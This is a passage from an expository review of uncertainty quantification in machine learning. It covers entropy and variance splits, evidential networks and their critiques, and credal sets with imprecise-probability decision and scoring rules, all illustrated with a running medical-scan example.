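Variance gives another split. Code the label as 1 for disease and 0 for no disease. A patient with disease probability $p$ then has a label variance of $p(1-p)$, and a standard identity, the law of total variance, gives

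$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p^{(m)}\big(1-p^{(m)}\big) + \text{Var}\big(p^{(m)}\big).$$

| | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Epistemic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan A, entropy (bits) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Scan B, entropy (bits) | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 53% |
| Scan A, variance | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0% |
| Scan B, variance | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 64% |

Both measures identify the same scan as the one that needs the specialist, but they give different percentages for how much of scan B's uncertainty is epistemic. Such a percentage means little unless the reader knows which measure produced it.

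With many classes, variance has a further drawback. If a class has an average probability of 0.01, its variance can't exceed 0.0099, even if the networks disagree about it as strongly as possible. A rare but dangerous disease might then hardly register. Toure and Stephens correct for this by dividing each class's variance by its average probability $\mu_k$. They show that

$$\text{mutual information} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{\text{Var}(p_k)}{\mu_k},$$

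in natural units (multiply by 1.44 for bits). The same variance therefore counts fifty times as much for a class with an average of 0.01 as for one with an average of 0.5. Each term is one class's contribution, so a hospital could refer patients whose uncertainty concerns a serious condition and ignore confusion between harmless ones. The formula is an approximation that works best when the predictions are close together. For scan B it gives 0.46 bits, compared with the exact 0.53. Toure and Stephens also found that the quality of the approximate posterior mattered at least as much as the choice of measure.

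### Cheaper estimates

All the methods so far need several runs of a network for each scan, and some need several trainings too. Grünefeld and colleagues estimate the epistemic variance from one trained network. If $g$ is the gradient of the predicted probability, meaning the rate at which it changes as each weight changes, then a small shift in the weights changes the prediction by about $g$ times the shift. The variance of the prediction is therefore roughly

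$$\text{Var}(p) \approx g^\top \Sigma\, g,$$

where $\Sigma$ contains the posterior variances and covariances of the weights. For a million weights, $\Sigma$ has $10^{12}$ entries. Grünefeld and colleagues replace it with the identity matrix, which treats all weights as equally uncertain and unrelated to each other. The estimate becomes the squared length of the gradient, $\|g\|^2$, and takes one run forward through the network and one backward. The aleatoric estimate is just $p(1-p)$.

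This is a drastic simplification, but they argue that the alternatives can be worse. The training data for large language models are usually unavailable, so anyone estimating $\Sigma$ has to use other texts, and the choice of texts distorts the result. They tested this on a network that sorts newsgroup posts into 20 topics. They ranked test posts by uncertainty using a $\Sigma$ computed from the full data, then compared that ranking with rankings based on approximations of $\Sigma$. The identity matrix gave a rank correlation of 0.979, while estimates from posts in a single subject area gave between 0.920 and 0.962.

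On small artificial problems where Markov chain Monte Carlo was feasible, its estimates of epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.99 with the method's. But the method can only rank inputs, because the true scale of the weight uncertainty is unknown and $\|g\|^2$ therefore doesn't give the size of the variance. More data would narrow a real posterior, but here it changes the estimate only by changing the trained weights.

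JUCAL, the calibration method that rescales both the temperature and the spread of an ensemble, deals with a related problem of scale. Heiss and colleagues observe that the amount of disagreement in an ensemble depends on settings such as the learning rate, the batch size and the strength of regularization. Engineers rarely choose these with disagreement in mind, so there is no reason to expect the right amount of it. If $f_m$ is network $m$'s list of raw scores and $\bar f$ is the average list, JUCAL outputs

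$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(1-c_2)\,\bar f + c_2 f_m}{c_1}\right),$$

and picks the pair $(c_1, c_2)$ with the lowest log loss on held-out examples. It can do this for an ensemble that someone else has already trained, since it needs only the outputs.

The choice of $c_2$ can change the split a lot. With $c_1$ at 1, halving the spread for scan B changes the two networks' probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, with a split of $1 = 0.811 + 0.189$. Doubling the spread instead changes them to 0.988 and 0.012, with a split of $1 = 0.095 + 0.905$. The averaged prediction is 0.5 in every case, so scan B's label can't help decide between these versions. JUCAL has to use other scans, where a change in the spread also changes the average. The savings come from needing fewer networks. In tests by Heiss and colleagues, five networks with JUCAL could outperform temperature-scaled ensembles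 of up to 50.

### Evidential networks

An evidential network is trained to output a second-order distribution directly. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced the best-known version in 2018. Instead of softmax probabilities, its last layer produces a non-negative number $e_k$ for each class, called evidence. Adding one to each gives the parameters $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$ of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over probability vectors. With two classes, the density at a disease probability of $\theta$ is proportional to $\theta^{\alpha_1-1}(1-\theta)^{\alpha_2-1}$. This has the same form as the posterior for the group of identical scans, with the evidence replacing the counts of ill and healthy patients.

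The averaged prediction for class $k$ is $\alpha_k/S$, where $S$ is the sum of the $\alpha_k$. *probly* (2026) describes an implementation that uses the vacuity, $K/S$, as its epistemic score, where $K$ is the number of classes. With no evidence, the parameters are (1, 1), every disease probability is equally plausible, and the vacuity is 1. With parameters of (50, 50), nearly all the weight is close to 0.5 and the vacuity is 0.02.

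Ideally, scan A would get parameters of about (50, 50) and scan B would get (1, 1). Exact formulas give the entropy splits as $1 = 0.993 + 0.007$ for scan A and $1 = 0.721 + 0.279$ for scan B, where the second term is the mutual information. Scan B's mutual information is lower than the ensemble's 0.531 because a flat distribution puts much of its weight on intermediate probabilities, whereas the ensemble's two networks predicted 0.1 and 0.9. A Dirichlet distribution with parameters of at least 1 can't have separate peaks at those two values.

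These methods are appealing because they require training only one network and running it once per scan, with no sampling. But *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021), a survey of these methods, warns that ordinary training does not favor the idealized outputs.

### The problem with learning uncertainty from labels

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, explain why a classifier cannot learn a spread over probabilities from labels in the way it learns a single probability. Each scan in the training data is labelled "disease" or "no disease". Over many cases, a proper scoring rule favours the true frequency, so we can use these labels to judge a predicted probability. The spread describes someone's state of knowledge, which the labels don't record. Learning it in the same way would require a sample of different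 true probabilities for the same scan, but a scan has only one.

The usual evidential loss averages an ordinary loss, such as the Brier score, over the second-order distribution $Q$. For the Brier score, this average equals the score of the mean prediction plus the variance, just as it does for the members of an ensemble. Both (1, 1) and (50, 50) have a mean of 0.5, which scores 0.5 whichever condition the patient has. The variance adds 0.167 for (1, 1) and only 0.005 for (50, 50). Training therefore favours the narrower distribution, and (5000, 5000) would do better still. Log loss and any other convex loss have the same effect. After 7 ill patients out of 10, the loss is lowest when $Q$ puts all its weight on exactly 0.7, which leaves no uncertainty about the probability after only 10 patients.

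Some methods score only the averaged prediction, which removes the reward for narrowness. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) shows that this leaves the spread undetermined. For example, Dirichlet distributions with parameters (1, 1) and (50, 50) have the same mean, so they receive the same loss for every label.

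Designers prevent the collapse by adding a penalty, $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the flat distribution. The result is a compromise between narrowness and flatness, and $\lambda$ sets its terms. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, work out exactly where the compromise lies. If the true class probabilities for an input are $q_k$ and the underlying loss is log loss, the best distribution is proportional to $\prod_k \theta_k^{q_k/\lambda}$, which is a Dirichlet with

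$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{q_k}{\lambda}.$$

The number of training examples doesn't appear. For scan A, with a true disease probability of 0.5, the target depends on $\lambda$ alone:

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Parameters | Vacuity | Standard deviation of the disease probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | (6, 6) | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | (51, 51) | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The Bayesian posterior for a group of identical scans has parameters equal to one plus the number of patients with each condition, which matches the formula above if $1/\lambda$ is the total number of patients. A network trained with $\lambda = 0.01$ is therefore trained to output the confidence that 100 copies of each scan would justify, whether the hospital had ten similar scans or ten thousand. This happens because the penalty applies once per training example, so its influence doesn't fade as examples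 accumulate, whereas a Bayesian prior counts only once. The formula also gives every familiar scan the same vacuity, because the $q_k$ sum to one.

No principle determines the value of $\lambda$. The implementation in *probly*, which uses the squared-error version of the loss, sets it to 1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for ImageNet. Bengs and colleagues consider lowering $\lambda$ as the dataset grows, but object that someone outside the learning process would then decide how uncertain the network should be.

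Shen and colleagues found an error in the proofs of two of the original critique's three theorems. The proofs treat the entropy of a distribution concentrated on one point as zero, but for continuous distributions, entropy falls without limit as the distribution narrows. With this corrected, the theorem about small values of $\lambda$ fails. The theorem about training with no penalty still holds. The formula above implies a stronger version of the theorem about large values of $\lambda$, in which some spread remains for any positive $\lambda$, however much data there is.

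The simulation by Bengs and colleagues is also weaker support than they suggest. They simulated up to 100,000 tosses of a fair coin and measured the entropy of the best distribution over its bias, on a scale where a flat distribution scores 9.97 bits. With $\lambda = 1$, the entropy fell from 9.62 bits after 10 tosses to 3.22 after 100,000. But the results were almost identical for 100 tosses with $\lambda = 1$ and 1,000 tosses with $\lambda = 10$ (8.19 bits each), as expected if the penalty counted once for the whole series. With one penalty per toss, as in the loss they criticize, the entropy should have stayed close to 9.97. They seem to have tested something much closer to proper Bayesian updating, which would explain why the uncertainty shrank.

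Better evidence comes from training actual networks. Shen and colleagues trained several kinds of evidential network on datasets of increasing size. As the datasets grew, accuracy on test images rose, but average mutual information hardly changed.

To judge the spread, Jürgens and colleagues drew 100 fresh training sets from the same source, trained an ordinary network on each, and recorded how much the predictions varied at every input. They call the result the reference distribution. Their test problem had a single input $x$ and a true probability of $0.5 + 0.4\sin(2\pi x)$, with training data only for $x$ between 0 and 0.5. Without a penalty, the evidential network's distribution was close to a single point, and its parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. With a penalty, the distribution was wider but still far from the reference, especially where there were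 no data. Changing $\lambda$ did not change the distance much. When the loss depended only on the averaged prediction, repeated runs on the same data gave very different spreads.

In their account, the penalty creates an "uncertainty budget" for the whole training set, and $\lambda$ sets its size. They admit that the reference distribution isn't the only valid measure of ignorance, since it depends on the type of network and the training method. A Bayesian with a strong prior could reasonably report something else. It is harder to defend a spread that varies from run to run or ignores the amount of data.

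### Replies from the defenders

Some users of evidential networks accept the criticism but keep using them. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which uses one to estimate how relevant search results are, concedes that nothing in the training drives the distribution toward the right spread. It defends the method as a useful heuristic because a penalty and early stopping keep the distribution from collapsing to a point. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) had reached a similar conclusion about evidential networks that predict numbers.

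Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, offer a more theoretical defence. Ordinary Bayesian updating adds one to the count of whichever class appears. A "tempered" version adds some other amount, giving each observation more or less influence. They show that evidential training amounts to learning how much to add for each input. In their view, the spread expresses uncertainty about the class probabilities given one trained network. It leaves out uncertainty about the weights, which are fixed. They accept that the spread doesn't vanish with unlimited data.

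To support this reading, they distorted CIFAR-10 images more and more heavily. Vacuity rose along with mutual information and variance, while disagreement in an ensemble followed a different pattern. But they calculated the first three quantities from the same Dirichlet output, using formulas that make all three roughly proportional to $1/S$ when $S$ is large, so the agreement is close to automatic. The rise with distortion is more informative, though it doesn't make the scores a measure of missing knowledge in the Bayesian sense. In this defence, they give the output a coherent meaning by dropping the claim that the critics attacked.

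Another reply is that many tasks need only a ranking. A lung network can detect a knee scan as long as it gives that scan a higher vacuity than it gives lung scans. Jürgens and colleagues agree, and think this probably explains why evidential networks do well at such tasks. Shen and colleagues go further and describe evidential networks as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. On CIFAR-10, they found that lowering $\lambda$ always improved detection. At their lowest value, 0.0001, the formula gives a vacuity of about 0.001 for every familiar image, regardless of how many images the network was trained on. The best setting for detection therefore makes the reported uncertainty on familiar images almost meaningless.

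Posterior networks, a later design, are meant to take the amount of data into account again. They estimate how densely each class's training examples cluster around an input, then multiply that density by the size of the dataset to get the evidence. This is much closer to counting similar patients. However, Shen and colleagues show that the usual loss for these networks has the same fixed target as before, and that the density estimates can fail even with a moderate number of features.

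As a remedy, Shen and colleagues prefer to train many ordinary networks on random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to match the spread of their predictions instead of learning the spread from labels. This gives the evidential network a collection of probabilities to learn from for each scan, which Bengs and colleagues said was missing. Its epistemic uncertainty did shrink as the training set grew. The hospital would still have to train all the original networks, but would need only one pass through one network for each new patient.

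## The argument that precise probabilities hide ignorance

A Bayesian who knows nothing about a coin usually starts with a flat prior over its probability of heads. For a hundred tosses, this prior makes every number of heads from 0 to 100 equally likely, so the probability of fewer than 17 heads is 17/101. That is slightly more than 1/6, the probability of rolling a one with a fair die, so someone who knows nothing about the coin would have to prefer a bet on fewer than 17 heads to a bet on the one. The philosopher James Joyce, who gives this example, doubts that ignorance can justify anything so specific, and says that adopting the flat prior amounts to "pretending that you have lots and lots of information".

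Joyce would use a credal set instead, as would the philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley. *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* (Carr, 2019) quotes all three before arguing against them. The dispute is about sets of probability distributions, not sets of labels.

### From thin evidence to a set of probabilities

The argument has four premises:

1. Stated uncertainty should be no more definite than the evidence supports.
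2. The evidence is often too thin or too mixed to favour one exact probability over its neighbours.
3. A single distribution gives every event an exact probability anyway.
4. A credal set can leave open whatever the evidence leaves open.

It follows that people with thin evidence should use a credal set and not a single distribution. Levi thought this applied even to people who can form exact probabilities. Carr is willing to accept that nobody can feel the difference between 0.8 and 0.8000001, but Levi's claim is much stronger.

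Much of the intuition comes from John Maynard Keynes, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014). He observed in 1921 that new evidence may raise or lower a probability but always adds to its weight, the amount of evidence behind it. A probability of 0.5 has a lot of weight for a coin known to be fair and none for Poisson's untossed coin. A credal set can show this difference by giving the fair coin only the value 0.5 and the untossed coin every value from 0 to 1.

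A single probability also makes it impossible to stay out of every bet. If one side of a bet has an expected value of 3, the other side has an expected value of −3, so at least one side always looks fair or better. Someone who uses the interval from 0.1 to 0.9 for scan B can refuse both sides of an even bet, because either could have a negative expected value. The encyclopedia gives a measure of how far the evidence is silent about an event $X$:

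$$1 - \big(\underline{P}(X) + \underline{P}(\text{not } X)\big),$$

where $\underline{P}$ is the lower probability. For scan B this is $1 - (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.8$. For a single distribution it is always 0, even if there was no evidence at all.

Credal sets can also arise when every individual probability is known. Suppose 60% of patients have one symptom and 70% have another, but nobody recorded how often the two occur together. The share with both could be anything from 30% to 60%. Multiplying the two figures to get 42% assumes that the symptoms are independent.

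In machine learning, Hüllermeier and Waegeman base the argument on the requirement that probabilities sum to one. Adding a candidate to a set makes the set less informative and leaves the other candidates as plausible as before. But making one outcome more probable always makes another less probable, so there is no equally obvious way to make a weaker claim with a distribution. They also quote the statistician Ronald Fisher, who called not knowing the chances and knowing them to be equal "two quite different states of knowledge".

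Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, want a model to start from complete ignorance and use data only to reduce it. Using the example of a roulette wheel whose bias is unknown, they argue that a Bayesian model may give all the numbers nearly equal probabilities whether the modeller knows nothing about the wheel or suspects a bias. This is true of the averaged prediction, but the posterior over possible biases could be very different in the two cases. They accept that hierarchical Bayesian models, which put priors on priors, can represent this kind of uncertainty. The example is therefore a good argument against reporting only the average, but not against second-order distributions.

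### Dividing up the outcomes

The usual way to express ignorance with one distribution is to give every outcome the same probability, a rule known as the principle of indifference. The probabilities then depend on how the outcomes are listed, so they can change without any new evidence. If a scan has two possible labels, "disease" and "no disease", the probability of disease is 1/2. If the hospital splits the disease into a viral and a bacterial form, each of the three labels gets 1/3, so the total probability of disease rises to 2/3. If the hospital instead splits "no disease" into "healthy lung" and "old scar", the probability of disease falls to 1/3.

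The same thing happens with continuous quantities. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a cube of unknown size. Suppose its edge is at most 2 metres long. A uniform distribution over the length gives a probability of 1/2 that the edge is shorter than 1 metre. A uniform distribution over the volume, which is at most 8 cubic metres, gives the same event a probability of 1/8. The encyclopedia mentions a real case from climate science, where some researchers describe how long ice stays in a cloud and others how fast it falls. The two are inversely related, so a uniform distribution over one isn't uniform over the other.

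The set of all possible distributions avoids this problem because it gives the disease a probability interval from 0 to 1 however the hospital divides up the labels.

Defenders of a single distribution can reply that the choice of labels is evidence. For example, a radiologist may separate two forms of a disease because both are common enough to matter. That is sometimes true, but the labels may also just reflect how someone organised the dataset.

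### Learning from a set of priors

The set of all distributions is useful only if it can shrink as data come in. Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model (1996) is a simple way to shrink it. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) introduces the model with Walley's example of drawing coloured marbles from a closed bag, but the model works equally well for a group of patients with identical-looking scans.

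Suppose $n_k$ of the first $N$ patients had condition $k$. A Dirichlet prior with parameters $st_1, \dots, st_K$ gives the next patient a probability of

$$\frac{n_k + s\,t_k}{N + s}$$

of having that condition. The $t_k$ are the prior guesses at the class probabilities, and they sum to one. The number $s$ determines how many observations the guesses count for. An ordinary Bayesian chooses one list of guesses. Walley fixed $s$ and used every possible list at once. Since $t_k$ can be as close as we like to 0 or 1, the lower and upper probabilities are

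$$\underline{P}(k) = \frac{n_k}{N+s}, \qquad \overline{P}(k) = \frac{n_k + s}{N+s}.$$

With $s = 2$, this amounts to adding two patients whose conditions nobody recorded. The lower probability is the result if neither had the disease, and the upper probability is the result if both did.

| Patients seen | Ill | Lower probability | Upper probability | Flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
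| 10 | 5 | 5/12 (0.417) | 7/12 (0.583) | 0.5 |
| 10 | 7 | 7/12 (0.583) | 9/12 (0.75) | 0.667 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.499 | 0.501 | 0.5 |

The width of the interval, $s/(N+s)$, depends only on the number of patients, so here it measures the amount of evidence.

Walley's interval doesn't change when the disease is split into subtypes. With 7 ill patients out of 10, a flat prior over two labels gives the disease a probability of 0.67. If the hospital splits the disease into ten subtypes and uses a flat prior over all eleven labels, the probability of having some form of it rises to 17/21, or 0.81. Walley's interval is 0.58 to 0.75 in both cases. Bernard calls this property representation invariance in *Analysis of Contingency Tables Using the IDM*. None of the standard Bayesian priors for ignorance satisfies both this property and the likelihood principle, under which the data should affect conclusions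 only through their probability under each hypothesis.

The model doesn't start from quite complete ignorance, though. Lecture slides from NC State (2022) describe its set of priors as "almost vacuous". With two classes and $s = 2$, the probability that the next two patients have different conditions is $\tfrac{4}{3}t(1-t)$, which is at most 1/3, compared with 1/2 for two tosses of a fair coin. Before seeing any patients, a doctor who uses this model would therefore have to regard an even bet that the next two will have the same condition as very favourable. Joyce's complaint about the flat prior applies here as well.

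The width of the interval also depends on $s$, which someone has to choose. With $s = 1$, the interval after 5 ill patients out of 10 would be 0.455 to 0.545, about half as wide. The model requires a count of identical cases, which a hospital rarely has for scans, so credal sets for neural networks have to come from other methods.

### Choosing a treatment with a credal set

Suppose a treatment gains 10 units if the patient is ill and loses 8 if the patient is healthy, while waiting gives 0. If the probability of disease is $p$, the treatment's expected value is

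$$10p - 8(1-p) = 18p - 8.$$

At 0.5 this is +1, so a doctor with a single probability of 0.5 treats the patient. Over scan B's interval from 0.1 to 0.9, it ranges from −6.2 to +8.2. Treatment is better than waiting if $p$ is above 4/9, and worse if it is below. Researchers have proposed several rules for such cases:

- **Gamma-maximin** chooses the action with the best worst case. The worst case is −6.2 for treatment and 0 for waiting, so the doctor waits.
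- **Maximality** rules out an action only if some other action is better under every distribution in the set. Neither action is better throughout, so the doctor may do either.
- **E-admissibility**, which Levi proposed, allows any action that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Treatment is best at 0.9 and waiting is best at 0.1, so again the doctor may do either.

Maximality and E-admissibility always give the same result with two actions, but can differ with more. Suppose the doctor can also give a half dose, which gains 4.5 if the patient is ill and loses 4.5 otherwise.

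| Action | Expected value at $p = 0.1$ | At $p = 0.5$ | At $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | −6.2 | +1 | +8.2 |
| Half dose | −3.6 | 0 | +3.6 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximality allows the half dose, because it is better than waiting when $p$ is 0.9 and better than full treatment when $p$ is 0.1. E-admissibility rules it out, because it is never the best of the three options. Waiting is better than the half dose whenever $p$ is below 4/9, and full treatment is better whenever $p$ is 4/9 or more.

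The choice of rule matters less as data accumulate. Suppose half the patients so far were ill, and the doctor uses Walley's model with $s = 2$. After 10 patients, the expected value of treatment is between −0.5 and +2.5. Gamma-maximin still recommends waiting, and the other rules still allow treating or waiting. After more than 16 patients, treatment is the best action throughout the interval, so all three rules recommend it. After 1,000 patients, its expected value is between 0.98 and 1.02. A doctor with a precise probability of 0.5 would have treated everyone from the start.

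Advocates of credal sets want this practical difference, but whether it is an improvement depends on the true probability. If that is 0.5, the cautious doctor gives up an average of 1 unit for each untreated patient. If it is 0.1, the cautious doctor avoids an average loss of 6.2 units per patient.

Maximality and E-admissibility often leave the decision open, which some critics regard as paralysis. The encyclopedia's defence is that credal sets were introduced partly to show when the evidence doesn't settle the choice. That is reasonable if a doctor can order another test, but a doctor who has to act now needs something besides the credal set to make the choice.

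### Does a second-order distribution already express ignorance?

A second-order distribution also distinguishes a coin known to be fair from one whose bias is unknown. If the first three tosses land heads, someone who starts with a flat prior over the bias raises their probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.8, while someone certain that the coin is fair stays at 0.5. Philosophers use the term "resilience" for this stability, and Carr cites it to show that people with precise probabilities can still take account of how much evidence they have.

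But according to the encyclopedia, resilience can't explain why someone would rather bet on the fair coin. The best-known evidence for such preferences comes from bets on an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If people maximise their expected winnings, no single probability distribution fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the opposite.

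With a credal set, the probability of blue can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The worst-case chance of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue. For "blue or yellow" it is 2/3, and for "red or yellow" it is 1/3. Under gamma-maximin, the better choices are therefore red and "blue or yellow", which are the bets many people choose. A second-order distribution doesn't lead to both choices if people use only its average, because the average is a single distribution.

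The urn shows that many people treat unknown chances differently from known ones, but it doesn't show that they should. Some economists think people are using a rule of thumb that works well in ordinary life, where a stranger who offers a bet may have rigged it. Ellsberg's pattern has also been rarer in some experiments than people used to think.

Using a classifier doesn't require an answer to this question. A doctor can use a second-order distribution to see which probabilities are plausible, and can still be cautious about them. The remaining objection to this approach is Joyce's complaint about the weights. The data largely determine the weights if the hospital has thousands of similar scans, but if it has none, they come from the prior, and there may be no good reason to choose that prior over another.

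### Problems with reasoning from sets

Adam Elga objected in 2010 that credal sets permit foolish sequences of choices. Suppose someone offers you two bets on a coin of unknown bias, one after the other. Bet A wins 15 on tails and loses 10 on heads. Bet B wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Taking both guarantees a profit of 5. But if the probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, each bet has an expected value between −10 and +15, so E-admissibility allows you to refuse A and then B. No single probability would allow this, because refusing A makes sense only if the probability of heads is at least 0.6, and refusing B only if it is at most 0.4.

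Elga claimed that no decision rule for credal sets could forbid refusing both bets, but accepted in a later erratum that some do. Carr notes that Gamma-maximin avoids the problem if you think ahead. If you already hold bet A, your worst case is a loss of 10, and adding bet B turns this into a certain gain of 5. Knowing this, you accept A. Other philosophers defend rules that allow you to refuse both, and argue that stricter rules give strange results elsewhere. A hospital could have the same problem if it applies E-admissibility to each scan separately when many decisions depend on the same unknown, such as the disease rate at a new clinic.

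Another objection is that learning something can make a credal set wider, an effect called dilation. In an example from the philosopher Roger White, you know nothing about whether a statement $X$ is true, but White knows. He paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, writes the true one of "$X$" and "not $X$" on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, and tosses it. Before you look, the probability of heads is exactly 0.5. The coin lands with "$X$" showing, so it landed heads if $X$ is true and tails if $X$ is false. The probability of heads now equals the probability of $X$, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Seeing "not $X$" would have given the same interval, so you could have predicted the widening before looking.

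Gamma-maximin then gives you a reason to avoid free information, a drawback that Carr also mentions. Suppose you can bet on heads, winning 3 if you are right and losing 2 if you are wrong. Before you look at the coin, the bet has an expected value of 0.5, so you accept. After you look, the worst case is a loss of 2, so you would decline, and if you plan ahead, you would prefer not to look.

Defenders reply that nobody has made a mistake about the coin, because every distribution in the set has changed exactly as Bayes' rule requires. People with different precise opinions about $X$ would also start out agreeing about heads and end up disagreeing. This answers the charge of irrationality well, but it makes the width of an interval a less reliable measure of evidence, as the encyclopedia acknowledges. Conflicting evidence causes a similar problem. If one reliable witness says that a coin favours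 heads and an equally reliable one says that it favours tails, you have more evidence than with no witnesses, but your interval may still be wide.

A set that represents complete ignorance also can't learn. If a test result is ten times as likely in ill patients as in healthy ones, Bayes' rule changes a disease probability of $p$ to

$$\frac{10p}{10p + (1-p)}.$$

The test raises a prior probability of 0.5 to 0.91, but it raises 0.0001 only to 0.001 and leaves 0 unchanged. If the prior values cover everything from 0 to 1, so do the posterior values, even with a much stronger test.

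Walley accepted this as a consequence of complete ignorance and recommended near-ignorance priors instead. The imprecise Dirichlet model can learn because each of its priors counts for only $s$ observations. With $s = 2$, if the first patient observed is ill, the lower probability of disease rises from 0 to 1/3.

However, this works only if the labels are correct. Some of the model's priors put nearly all their weight on disease probabilities very close to 0. A single correct diagnosis is decisive evidence against those values, because they imply that almost no patients are ill. But if every diagnosis has even a small chance of being wrong, all the recorded cases could be mistakes, and the interval stays at 0 to 1 no matter how many patients the hospital records. This is a serious limitation in medicine, where some diagnoses are bound to be wrong.

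### Can one be unsure and still have an exact probability?

Carr argues that credal sets are arbitrary in the same way that their advocates say precise probabilities are. In an example from Elga, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. No exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems right. But it is also hard to say why the answer should be an interval from 0.2 to 0.8 rather than one from 0.2 to 0.80001.

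Advocates could say that both intervals are acceptable, but then several exact probabilities might be equally acceptable. They could use the interval from 0 to 1 whenever they don't know the true chance, but then they would use it for almost everything. Or they could give values less weight the closer they are to the ends of the interval. Carr thinks this is their best option, but it turns the credal set into a second-order distribution.

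Walley partly conceded the point about arbitrary limits. An interval can be an incomplete description of someone's beliefs, in which case its limits mark only how far the description goes. Carr replies that this doesn't help anyone who thinks rational beliefs themselves must be imprecise.

Carr thinks a rational person may have an exact probability while being unsure whether it is the right one. Imprecise evidence requires this uncertainty but not an imprecise belief. Carr compares this with promising someone £100 if they wear neon yellow trousers to a lecture. If they arrive in a borderline shade, it may be unclear whether you owe them the money, but it doesn't follow that you should pay them in some unclear way.

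Carr doesn't say which exact probability to use for the toothpaste, and thinks the theory shouldn't. This is less satisfying for an engineer, who has to choose an output. Carr's argument is about what a person may believe. A person who assigns a probability of 0.5 also has beliefs about the evidence behind it, which a classifier that outputs only 0.5 leaves out. If Carr is right, premise 1 still gives the hospital a reason to want more than one number per class, but a second-order distribution would meet that need, so it doesn't follow that the hospital has to use a credal set.

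### Scoring a set of probabilities

A hospital can check a precise forecaster with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, but no equally simple rule exists for credal sets. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld and the statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved an early result on this problem in 2012. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) summarises it as showing that any continuous scoring rule must either give some forecasters a reason to misreport or let more precise forecasts dominate some imprecise ones. Later authors found that such rules can reward false precision.

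Singh and colleagues call a scoring rule proper if, under every distribution in the forecaster's credal set, an honest report does at least as well on average as any other report. They prove that only a rule that ignores the report meets this condition, and such a rule gives no incentive for honesty.

To see why, suppose we extend the Brier score by giving the report "anywhere from 0 to 1" a loss of $a$ if the patient is ill and $b$ if the patient is healthy. A forecaster who is certain that the disease probability is $p$ expects a loss of $2p(1-p)$ from reporting $p$ and $ap + b(1-p)$ from reporting the interval. The interval's expected loss must not be lower, or this forecaster would do better by reporting the interval instead of $p$. But a completely ignorant forecaster also has $p$ in the credal set, and for that forecaster the interval's expected loss under $p$ must not be higher. The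 two losses must therefore be equal for every $p$. Setting $p = 0$ gives $b = 0$, and setting $p = 1$ gives $a = 0$. But then at $p = 0.5$ the interval has an expected loss of 0 and the precise forecast has an expected loss of 0.5, so no choice of $a$ and $b$ works.

Evidential networks had a similar problem, and replacing their second-order distributions with credal sets doesn't solve it.

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, avoid the impossibility result by tying the score to a decision and requiring less of honest reports. The user applies the worst-case rule to the reported set $Q$ and chooses the action

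$$a_Q = \arg\min_a \max_{q \in Q} \mathbb{E}_q[\ell(a, Y)],$$

where $\ell(a, y)$ is the loss from action $a$ when the true condition is $y$. The forecaster's score is the loss that the user then suffers. They also assume that the data come from a whole set of distributions, for example because a coin's bias changes between tosses, and judge a forecast by its worst average loss over that set. With this definition, no report can do better than the true set.

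However, a precise forecast can sometimes do as well as a credal set. Suppose scans like B come from clinics whose disease rates range from 0.1 to 0.9. In our choice between treating and waiting, the credal set leads us to wait, but so would a precise forecast of 0.3. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that, for any fixed decision, there are sets for which some precise forecast does just as well.

The credal set has an advantage when the forecaster doesn't know what the decision will be. Suppose another doctor has to decide whether to send the patient home, which gains 10 if the patient is healthy and loses 8 if the patient is ill, while keeping the patient in gives 0. Given a forecast of 0.3, this doctor sends the patient home, which loses an average of 6.2 at a clinic where 90% are ill. No other single probability would lead both doctors to choose the safe option. The first doctor treats at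 any probability above 4/9, the second sends the patient home at any probability below 5/9, and every probability falls into at least one of those ranges. Given the credal set, the first doctor waits and the second keeps the patient in, with a worst case of 0 for both. Fröhlich and Williamson prove more generally that for any report that differs from the true set, there is some decision for which the true set does strictly better.

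They also find that the forecast with the best score can be miscalibrated, meaning it underestimates the losses from following its recommendations. Precise forecasters don't face this conflict, because the true probabilities give both the best score and good calibration.

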